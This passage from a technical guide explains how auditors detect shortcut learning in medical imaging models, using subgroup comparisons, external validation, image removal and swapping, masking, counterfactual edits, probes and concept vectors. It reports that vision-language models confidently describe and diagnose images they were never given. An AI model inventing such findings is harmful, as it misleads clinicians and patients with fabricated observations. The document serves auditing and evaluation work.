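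The number of cases an auditor must collect depends on the rarer group. Only a quarter of the Munich cases had no drain, so finding 121 of them would mean collecting about 484 pneumothoraces. If the auditor uses every case with a drain instead of making the groups equal, 228 drained and 76 undrained cases are enough, for a total of 304. Testing many cues requires larger groups, because some gaps will appear by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, the requirement in the example rises from 121 to 205 per group.

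Sensitivity is also calculated only from patients who have the disease. A model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, for instance after the lung has re-expanded, so the auditor should also compare false alarm rates between patients without a pneumothorax who have a drain and those who don't.

Subgroup tests normally require someone to have recorded the cue. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched without such records for subgroups where a classifier performed poorly. They audited an image classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on 22,281 radiographs. They combined the classifier's prediction for each image with a numerical summary from CLIP, the general-purpose contrastive model, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into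 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and beam direction.

The method accounts for part of that wider range. The algorithm sorted images partly by the classifier's prediction, so the worst group consisted almost entirely of images that the classifier had called positive. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model clears) was 0.02, but this is little help in identifying a cue. The second-worst group was more informative. Its accuracy was 0.76, and it contained an unusual number of pacemakers. Several other groups did not correspond closely to any recorded fact. Bissoto and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the gaps, but a weak group is small enough for a clinician to look through. The method doesn't need the classifier's activations,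 unlike the clustering that separated images with and without drains in the earlier study.

### Testing at another hospital

External validation, which uses data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, exposes shortcuts that work only at the training hospitals. It can miss a shortcut when the new hospital shares the confound, and the Munich data show how serious this problem can be. The test there was external because the prototype described above had never trained on images from that hospital. Its overall AUROC for pneumothorax on one side was 0.726, while established classifiers trained only on public collections reached at most 0.778.

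But 74.9% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 12.7% of the controls. A rule that ignored the lungs and reported a pneumothorax whenever it found a drain would have a sensitivity of 0.749 and a specificity of 0.873. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two, here 0.81. This rule would therefore have outscored all of these classifiers at a hospital that was new to them.

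An auditor can run this calculation before looking at the model's score. If the cue alone predicts the disease at the new hospital, good performance there isn't evidence that the model avoids the shortcut. The auditor can then choose patients so that the cue is equally common in those with and without the disease. The Munich data would allow a test set with 170 cases and 293 controls with drains, and the same numbers of each without drains. Detecting drains wouldn't improve the model's performance on that set.

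A poor result may also have causes other than a shortcut. Rueckel and colleagues attributed the low scores of one established classifier partly to harder images, since their patients were often critically ill and staff took many of the radiographs with mobile machines. If performance falls at a new hospital, the auditor should repeat the subgroup comparison there before blaming a shortcut.

### Removing the image

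Subgroups and new hospitals test for cues in the image. To look for cues in the wording of the question, the auditor can ask it without the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with four leading models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). They used six benchmarks, three of them medical, and kept the prompts the same but left out the images. Their mirage score measures how much of the accuracy survives:

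mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

For example, MicroVQA contains 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without images and 61.5% with images, so its mirage score was 71%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

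The same team also trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the radiographs. On questions held back from training, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it was trained on this benchmark's style of question, its success shows how well the answers can be predicted from the wording. It doesn't show that the larger models used the same patterns.

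Models often describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images and found that, on average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that was not attached, GPT-5 reported clear lungs and no pneumothorax. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of nonexistent medical images leaned toward disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. An auditor should therefore check what a product does when an upload fails. The invented descriptions looked no different from real ones, which is one reason to look for signs of a missing image in the activations.

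An audit that tells the model the image is missing may underestimate how many questions it can answer without one. GPT-5.1 scored lower on the three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. The paper suggests that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were present, but the team did not examine the model's internals to confirm this.

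A high mirage score needs careful interpretation because it includes lucky guesses. The test set of VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark, has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% on these questions with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. The auditor should always report the score that guessing would give.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, reduced the problem by using 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with images and 37.7% without. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, so the original options had probably contained clues to the answer. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) also reports above-chance accuracy when models received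 only the answer options.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response, but it makes the drop in accuracy look as if the model relies unusually heavily on the image. Auditors should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The size of the problem varies between benchmarks and models. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that four medical benchmarks, including VQA-RAD, are hard to solve from text alone. But one model in the study was most accurate, at 54.8%, when it received no image.

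### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure for removing the compromised questions. The auditor runs every candidate model on the benchmark without images and deletes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The auditor can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions that model can answer. The auditor then tests the candidate models on the remaining questions with images.

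The team applied the procedure, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two of the benchmarks. On MicroVQA, 240 of the 1,042 questions remained, and accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These low scores understate how much the models use the images. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and the procedure deletes those questions too. All three models answered the remaining questions wrongly from the text alone, so any model that still relies on the text will tend to get them wrong as well. That would explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing.

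The cleaned benchmark also depends on which models were used to clean it, and adding another model would remove more questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning and warn against treating the scores as absolute. Some compromised questions may also remain. The cleaned score is therefore of limited use to a hospital deciding whether one model is good enough.

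Every test that removes the image has a more basic limitation. A model that can guess an answer from the question may still use the radiograph when it has one. The result also depends on the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three VLMs that normally used the image then either declined to answer or said "no" whenever they were asked whether a finding was present, so their accuracy equaled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct.

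### Swapping the radiograph

Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's avoids this difficulty, because the model still receives an ordinary chest image. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight open-weight systems. Five were VLMs, and two were language models that received only the question. The eighth, a set of simple classifiers on top of the chest X-ray encoder RAD-DINO, received only the image.

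The 2,548 yes-or-no questions came from three sources. In one block of 452, the finding was always present and a radiologist had marked its location. In a second block of 1,400, the correct answer was yes for 650 and no for 750. The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a planted error, described the radiograph.

For each of the 1,852 questions about the presence of a finding, the researchers drew two replacement radiographs from other patients. One had the same label as the original and the other had the opposite label. If the original showed a pneumothorax, for example, the model saw another patient's pneumothorax in one test and a radiograph without pneumothorax in the other. The question stayed the same. The team then calculated three rates from the answers that had been correct on the original image:

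- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), or how much more often answers change when the label changes than when it stays the same.

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 1,249 of these questions correctly on the original images. It kept 76.1% of the answers after the same-label swap, so it changed 23.9%. It changed 53.5% after the opposite-label swap. Its SSP is therefore

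53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6.

A perfect model would have an SSP of 100. A model that always answers yes never changes its answer and gets 0 − 0 = 0. One that answers at random changes half of its answers under both swaps and also gets 0. A default answer that is often correct on the benchmark can therefore raise a model's accuracy but not its SSP.

The researchers set the criteria for three categories of behavior before running the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if its SSP is above zero and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It ignores the image if its UAR is 100 and its OFR is 0, each calculated from at least 100 cases. Any other system is unstable because its answers change without following the label.

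| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions (%) | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | Image | 72.2* | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
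| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores image |

*Presence questions only. Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the formula because some answers were missing.

Two VLMs that received the radiographs were less accurate than the version of MedGemma that received only text. When the new radiograph had the opposite label, even the systems that used the image left roughly half of their originally correct answers unchanged, which made those answers wrong.

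The researchers also compared the systems on 1,976 questions whose answers depended on the radiograph. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The text-only MedGemma scored 53.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and Gemma 63.4%, so access to the image helped only modestly.

Image use also depended on the disease. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), the four image-using systems changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung), three of the four changed only 2 to 6%. An auditor should therefore run the swaps separately for each disease the hospital wants the model to detect. Each system's category seems fairly stable, since all eight stayed in the same categories on 1,380 questions from Stanford's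 CheXpert collection.

### Covering the evidence

Covering part of a radiograph tests whether an answer depends on that part. For the 452 questions with a marked location, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box and counted how many correct answers changed. They also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This control is needed because a black rectangle is unusual in a radiograph and might change an answer wherever it is placed.

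MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the mask covered the marked region and 15.3% when it covered the matched region. The difference of 18.2 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the model depends on the marked evidence than the 33.5% alone. The RAD-DINO classifiers followed the label most closely in the swaps but changed only 6.3% of their answers when the mask covered the marked region.

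If an answer stays the same after masking, the model is not necessarily using a shortcut. The finding may extend beyond the box, and some findings had several boxes and the mask covered only one. Two radiologists also reviewed 120 of the boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

MedGemma's confidence didn't help to separate correct answers that changed under the mask from those that did not. It averaged 95.0% for the answers that changed and 99.7% for those that didn't, so an auditor cannot assume that the most confident answers are based on the marked evidence.

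Radiologists in the study also viewed the masked images. On 100 radiographs with a finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their initially correct answers when the mask covered the marked region, and another changed 13.3%. The three VLMs in the image-using category fell between them, at 20.5 to 27.7%. Because these two radiologists differed so widely, there is no obvious rate that a good model should reach.

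The two radiologists were clearly better at the task itself. They also read 200 unmasked radiographs, half with the finding in question and half without it, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored 50.0 to 73.0%. False alarms were the main weakness of the four systems that used the image. These systems answered yes for 40 to 49% of the radiographs without the finding. The comparison may somewhat favor the radiologists, who saw the images at 512 × 512 pixels while the systems received them at 224 × 224.

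All three radiologists in the study read another set of 80 radiographs, all showing the finding, and scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered yes. A claim that a model outperforms doctors therefore means little unless the test includes enough patients without the disease.

### Editing one cue at a time

A model can pass a swap test and still rely on a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement radiographs only on the label of the finding in question, so devices and scanner characteristics could change along with the disease. If a radiograph with a collapsed lung and a drain is replaced with one that has neither, a model that detects only drains will change its answer correctly. The test shows that the model used the image, but not which part of it.

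The auditor can control for some of these differences when choosing the replacements. On the 680 questions whose two replacements had the same beam direction as the original, the SSP of the image-using systems was 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all questions. Beam direction may therefore explain some of the original premium, although the smaller set of questions may also have differed in other ways. An auditor interested in drains could match on drains the same way, given enough labeled images.

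Editing an image gives tighter control, because the patient and the rest of the radiograph stay the same. DeGrave and colleagues did this with side markers in COVID-19 images. A drain is harder to edit convincingly. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) erased a pneumothorax and left the drain in place, using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The classifier they tested still detected a pneumothorax, because it was responding to the drain.

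Like the model under test, the editing model can be biased. It learned from radiographs in which drains and pneumothoraces occur together, so when the user asks it to remove the pneumothorax, it may remove the drain too. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore use two masks. One marks the region to edit, and the text instruction applies only there. The other marks the region to keep, which the software restores after every generation step. The model may adjust the rest of the image so that the edit blends in.

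This works best when the disease and the cue occupy different parts of the image. A chest drain often passes through the space where the air has collected, so the two masks may overlap. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited radiograph can follow the instruction but also alter another finding or move a device. A radiologist should check the edited images, and the auditor should make harmless edits of similar size to see whether editing alone changes the model's answers.

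If removing only the drain reliably changes the model's answer from yes to no, the auditor has direct evidence that the model relies on the drain. The test covers only that cue, so every other suspected cue needs its own edit or its own matched patients. All of these tests can therefore miss a shortcut that nobody has thought to vary, particularly if it is as common at the new hospital as at the old one.

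## Checking for a suspected shortcut with probes and concept directions

External tests show whether a cue changes a model's answers, but not where the model carries information about the cue. An auditor who can name the cue and access the model's activations can train a linear probe (a simple classifier) on them to check whether they contain that information. Researchers have mostly probed image classifiers and image encoders, and less often the language part of a generative VLM.

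### Training a linear probe

To test for a drain signal, the auditor first collects radiographs labeled "drain" or "no drain". Pneumothorax should be equally common in both groups, because otherwise the probe could score well by detecting the disease. In the Munich collection described earlier, 63% of the radiographs with a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 8% of those without (excluding cases with air on both sides). *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a similarly balanced set of 480 chest radiographs, with equal numbers from each group by sex, age and race.

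The auditor then runs the images through the model, leaves its weights unchanged, and records the activations at one layer. A layer usually produces a list of numbers for each region of the image, and the auditor can average these into a single list *a*. The probe turns this list into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)),

where *w* contains one weight per neuron, *w*·*a* is the sum of each weight times its neuron's activation, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*.

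The auditor has to score the probe on images from patients who supplied none of its training images. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 neurons can almost always fit the labels of 500 training images perfectly, even when those labels are random.

A probe's good score on new patients can still be misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing each probe with one trained on a control task. They probed a language model, ELMo, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The comparison is measured by selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

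| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

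Auditors have to adapt the control task for radiographs. Words recur in new sentences, but each patient's image is new, so no probe could predict random labels given to individual images. Scanners and hospitals do recur, and a probe might detect only those. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a probe might detect only an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. An auditor can similarly shuffle labels among images from the same scanner.

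Suppose a ward scanner and a clinic scanner each supply 100 images, and drains appear in 60 of the ward images and 10 of the clinic images. A probe that detects only the scanner correctly labels 60 of the 70 images with drains and 90 of the 130 without, so its AUROC is (0.857 + 0.692) / 2, or about 0.77. Shuffling the drain labels within each scanner leaves these counts unchanged, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can also reach about 0.77. If the real probe scores 0.80, it uses little information beyond the scanner, but if it scores 0.95, it must also use something that differs between images from the same scanner.

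A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the cue is absent, because the model may encode it nonlinearly. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the linear signal for patients' sex from the activations of image encoders, but a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the model relies on the cue. Before the removal, linear probes in the same study predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.942, yet removing the signal lowered the AUROC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing its signal lowered the AUROC for chest findings by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 patient attributes.

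### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. The weights of a linear probe can serve as one. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, score an image by projecting its activation *a* onto the CAV *h*:

*s* = *h*·*a* = *h*₁*a*₁ + *h*₂*a*₂ + … .

This is the same calculation as for the drain feature in the earlier two-neuron example. A higher score means the concept is more likely to be present.

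These scores can help an auditor correct labels. Pahde and colleagues trained image classifiers on radiographs from CheXpert, where pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart. They then fitted CAVs for pacemakers and found that some high-scoring images contained unlabeled ones. A person can check the highest-scoring images, correct their labels, refit the CAV and repeat. CAVs were generally better than even the best single neuron at ranking images with artifacts above those without. The pacemaker CAV worked in late layers but failed in early ones.

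### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

An auditor may also use the CAV to estimate how much the concept affects the model's output, usually by calculating how the output changes when the activation moves a small distance along the CAV. This works only if the CAV points in the direction that the concept moves the activation. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that a classifier's weights can point in a different direction.

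An imaginary layer with two neurons illustrates the problem. Adding a drain to an image raises the first neuron's activation by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Image brightness, which is unrelated to whether a drain is present, changes both activations equally.

| Image | Activation without drain | Activation with drain |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Medium | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
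| Bright | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

A classifier trained to maximize separation learns the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels out the brightness. Every image without a drain scores 0, and every image with one scores 2. The drain moves the activation along (1, 0), where images score −2, 0 and 2 without a drain and 0, 2 and 4 with one. Because these scores overlap, the AUROC along (1, 0) is only 7/9, or 0.78.

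Now suppose that the rest of the model adds the two neurons to get its pneumothorax score. A drain raises this score by 2. But moving along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), raises one neuron and lowers the other by the same amount, so an auditor using that direction would conclude that the drain has no effect. The auditor could also make the opposite error. If the pneumothorax score is the second neuron alone, the drain has no effect, but the auditor would conclude that it lowers the score.

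The average activation is (2, 0) with a drain and (0, 0) without one. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0), which is the right direction. The 2022 paper calls this difference a pattern-based CAV and the classifier's weights a filter-based CAV. It also derives how far the classifier's direction tilts when the concept moves only the first neuron. Suppose that unrelated variation with a variance of 1 runs at an angle *τ* to the second neuron's axis, and that each neuron also has separate noise with variance *σ*². The direction (1, *w*₂) separates the groups best when

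*w*₂ = −sin *τ* cos *τ* / (*σ*² + cos² *τ*).

At 45° with no separate noise, *w*₂ is −1, as in the example. With *σ*² = 0.5, *w*₂ is −0.5 and the tilt shrinks from 45° to 27°.

The same trade-off appeared in real image classifiers. The researchers used three datasets in which they controlled the concept and therefore knew its true direction. At all 13 layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights were better at detecting the concept. An auditor should therefore use the weights to find images with drains and the difference of averages to measure their effect.

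The difference of averages also includes anything that tends to accompany the cue. In the Munich collection, pneumothorax was 56 percentage points more common in images with a drain than in those without. If the effects of the drain and the disease simply add up, a drain direction computed from those images would also contain 56% of the shift that pneumothorax causes. Making pneumothorax equally common in both groups prevents this.

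### Planted shortcuts at different depths

A cue may be readable in some layers but not others. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) investigated this in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* by planting shortcuts in CheXpert radiographs and training image classifiers to tell pneumothorax images from normal ones. In one version of the training data, every pneumothorax image had faint random noise across it. In two other versions, every pneumothorax image had a small square, which stayed in the same place in one version and varied in position in the other.

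Tests on images in which each cue was equally common with and without the disease showed that the classifiers relied heavily on these cues. The classifier trained with noise found every pneumothorax in images with noise and none in images without it, a sensitivity gap of 100 percentage points. The gap was also 100 points for the fixed square and 99 for the moving one. A classifier trained on clean images had a gap of 13 points for noise and at most 2 for the squares, so noise can affect detection somewhat even without a learned shortcut.

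Boland and colleagues then attached linear probes at successive depths. These probes predicted pneumothorax, not the planted cue. The team measured each probe's confidence by the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5,

confidence = |*p* − 0.5|,

which is 0 when the probe is undecided and 0.5 when it is certain. Noise made the probes much more confident than those in the clean classifier from the earliest layers. The squares had a large effect only in later layers. The likely reason is that early layers already detect simple texture, while recognizing a shape takes more processing.

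This comparison is convincing because the classifiers' training data differed only in the planted cue. The intermediate layers were also useful for correcting the shortcut, not just detecting it. The team tried to remove it by training a new classifier to imitate one that had seen only clean images. The sensitivity gap for noise was 83 points when the new classifier imitated only the final output, and 27 points when it also imitated the probes at all 17 intermediate layers.

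### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues applied this method to real cues in the MedCLIP study mentioned earlier. They froze the image encoder, attached a probe to each of its 16 blocks and one to its final averaged output, and trained all 17 probes to detect pneumothorax in the NIH collection. As in the experiment with planted cues, none of the probes learned to detect the suspected cue.

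The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. This gap is far smaller than the one in the original drain study, but that is not reassuring, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without pneumothorax by drain. Drain status therefore did not vary within either group, and a probe that detected only drains would score about 0.5 in both, with no gap. Comparing untreated patients with controls who have a drain, as the Munich study did, would be a stronger test.

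Confidence stayed low through the early blocks and rose from block 13. It reached 0.35 to 0.41 for images with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among images without pneumothorax, it was higher when a drain was present. The paper treats the curves as a sign of a drain shortcut because the late rise resembles the pattern for the planted squares and a drain is also a localized object.

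But the largest difference was between images with and without the disease, and probes that recognized the collapsed lung itself in late layers could also produce that difference. There was also no version of MedCLIP trained on images without drains for comparison. And confidence doesn't show which answer a probe favored, since a confidence of 0.41 can mean a probability of 0.91 or 0.09.

The team also trained probes for pneumothorax on the Spanish PadChest collection, whose images came from machines made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC). Confidence jumped as early as block 3, as it might if the probes were detecting a scanner's noise pattern. The curve for IDC images with pneumothorax rests on only the four cases mentioned earlier. IDC images also have an "R" marker in the corner, which is a local cue, so the curves can't show whether the probes were detecting the noise pattern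 or the marker.

The AUROCs from this test are more informative about the scanner. The final probe's AUROC was 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on IDC images and 0.875 on both together. As in the pneumonia study that pooled two hospitals, comparisons across machines raise the pooled AUROC. Of the 82 pneumothorax images, 78 came from Philips machines. The three AUROCs imply that the probe ranks these 78 above the disease-free IDC images in at least 94% of pairs, but it ranks them above the disease-free Philips images in only 80%.

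The same 78 images appear in both comparisons, so the difference must come from lower scores for the disease-free IDC images. In the training data, 219 of the 248 pneumothorax images came from Philips machines, so the probe could do better by using the scanner as a cue. It may also have used something linked to the scanner, such as how ill the patients were.

Poor labels add to the uncertainty about drains. A network labeled drains in the NIH images without pneumothorax. It detected one in 46% of these images in the test set, compared with 12.7% of the controls in Munich. Sicker patients may explain some of this difference. The team also found three missed drains in the five images it inspected. The paper presents these as standout cases, so they don't give an error rate, but such errors can hide a real difference between the groups.

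Even with perfect labels, this design would show only what a new classifier can learn from MedCLIP's frozen activations. MedCLIP normally compares an image with sentences, whereas the probes learned from NIH labels. Drains and pneumothorax often occur together in the NIH collection, so the probes may have picked up a shortcut that MedCLIP's own answers do not use. The confidence curves are therefore indirect evidence of a shortcut and a reason to test the model's answers directly.

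### Answers that do not rest on the image

Researchers can also use probes to look for shortcuts in the wording of a question. Asadi and colleagues showed that VLMs often answer questions about images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behavior when the image is present. They probed two general-purpose generative VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, using radiology questions from VQA-RAD and questions from two other benchmarks, one of them medical.

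Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so the team used a proxy. They asked each question with and without the image. They labeled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it was unsure or could not answer. They set aside ambiguous cases. The proxy can be wrong, because a model might guess correctly without the image and then reach the same answer by examining the image.

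A probe could also learn which topics or phrases tend to produce mirage-like answers. To reduce this risk, the team had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and meaning but different labels. They also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the answers. The table gives accuracy after training on the matched pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

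| Model and questions | Linear probe (%) | Words only (%) | Difference probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, all three benchmarks | 72.2 | 64.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, all three benchmarks | 61.2 | 52.2 | 77.4 |

On the matched pairs, the linear probes did better than the word classifier, so the activations seem to contain some information about the label beyond the wording. The samples were small, with only 98 matched examples for Ovis on VQA-RAD. Without matching, the word classifier scored 75.4% on that benchmark and the linear probe only 68.1%, so an auditor who skipped the matching could easily conclude that the probe had detected more than the wording.

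The difference probe received the activations with the image minus those without it. Its accuracy is hard to interpret because the label also comes from comparing the model's behavior with and without the image. For example, if the model replies that it cannot see an image, the activations for that reply may reveal the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the image encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model. An auditor who probed only the encoder would therefore have missed this behavior.

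The paper proposes that models give mirage-like answers either by answering from the text and ignoring the image, or by forming an internal representation of an image that does not exist. The main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues to the answer. On average, Ovis assigned the correct answer a lower probability after a VQA-RAD question than after an uninformative prompt, but a higher probability after questions from the other benchmarks.

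Another result fits the proposal less well. If the two mechanisms corresponded to questions that people can and cannot answer without the image, separate probes for each type should have been more accurate, but they scored only 58 to 61%. The researchers did not alter any activations to test either mechanism, and they describe the distinction as a hypothesis.

### Choosing the layer, the cases and the controls

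The safest approach is to probe several depths of the image encoder and, in a generative model, of the language model too. Scanner noise may show up in early layers and drains in later ones, but the clearest evidence for this pattern comes from image classifiers with planted cues, so it doesn't justify skipping layers. The auditor should choose the best layer on one set of patients and report its score on another. For the models' attention components, Ben-Levi and colleagues report the best test scores among many locations, so these results are too optimistic.

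The number of labeled cases depends on the precision the auditor needs. If a probe is 80% accurate, 100 test images give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 400 give about 4. Each important subgroup needs enough cases of its own to reach the required precision.

The direction of a CAV also varies with the examples used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that this variance is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of randomly chosen comparison images. Using four times as many therefore halves the typical error from this source. Adding comparison images does not correct bad labels, so someone should also check the images where the probe and the label disagree.

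For a drain probe, the most useful controls are matching the rate of pneumothorax between images with and without drains and shuffling the labels within each scanner. A probe of written answers must be compared with a classifier given only the words. The auditor can also probe an untrained network with the same architecture. If that probe detects the cue just as well, the original probe's success is not evidence that the model learned to represent the cue.

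When probes find several cues, the auditor should first test those most closely linked to the disease in the hospital's own patients, rather than those the probes predict most accurately. In Kim and colleagues' data, the strength of the association between a patient attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much detection depended on that attribute. How accurately a probe could predict the attribute explained almost no additional variation.

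## Searching for unsuspected shortcuts among neurons and learned features

A probe can find only cues that the auditor has thought to label, so it would miss a surprise such as the reversed black and white in some of Mount Sinai's radiographs. To find unsuspected cues, an auditor can start with the model's neurons or features, work out what each one responds to, and pick out those that respond to something other than disease.

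A quick first check is to take one image, find the images with the most similar activations, and see what they share. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* (2026) suggests this check for contrastive models, whose activations may group images by hospital or scanner instead of by disease. The check works best for cues that affect the whole activation, so it may not reveal a small cue such as a drain.

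### Labeling neurons

To find out what a neuron responds to, the auditor runs a large set of images through the model, sorts them by the neuron's activation, and looks at the top 20 or 30. If they all show a ruler beside a skin lesion, "ruler" is a reasonable label. The auditor flags labels that describe devices, annotations, positioning or image quality.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may have several things in common. If they all show a pneumothorax, a drain and an "R" marker, the auditor has to find out which part of the image activates the neuron, or look for images that contain only one of the three.

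A layer with 512 neurons and 20 images per neuron gives 10,240 images to examine, so researchers usually automate the labeling. They can ask a VLM what the images have in common, have a language model read the accompanying reports, or compare the images with a prepared list of phrases. Each method can miss a shortcut. The VLM may not recognize the cue, the reports may not mention it, and the list contains only what its author thought of.

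In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped predictions instead of labeling neurons. For each image, they computed a heat map of the pixels that supported the model's answer. They clustered similar maps, so a person had to look at only a few examples from each cluster. For some pictures of horses, the model was responding to a copyright tag in the corner. The method suits cues that appear in the same place each time, such as side markers. It is less suited to drains, whose position varies, or to scanner noise, which covers the whole image.

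### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated both the labeling and the flagging in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The figures below come from their January 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article on August 14, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute behind the method.

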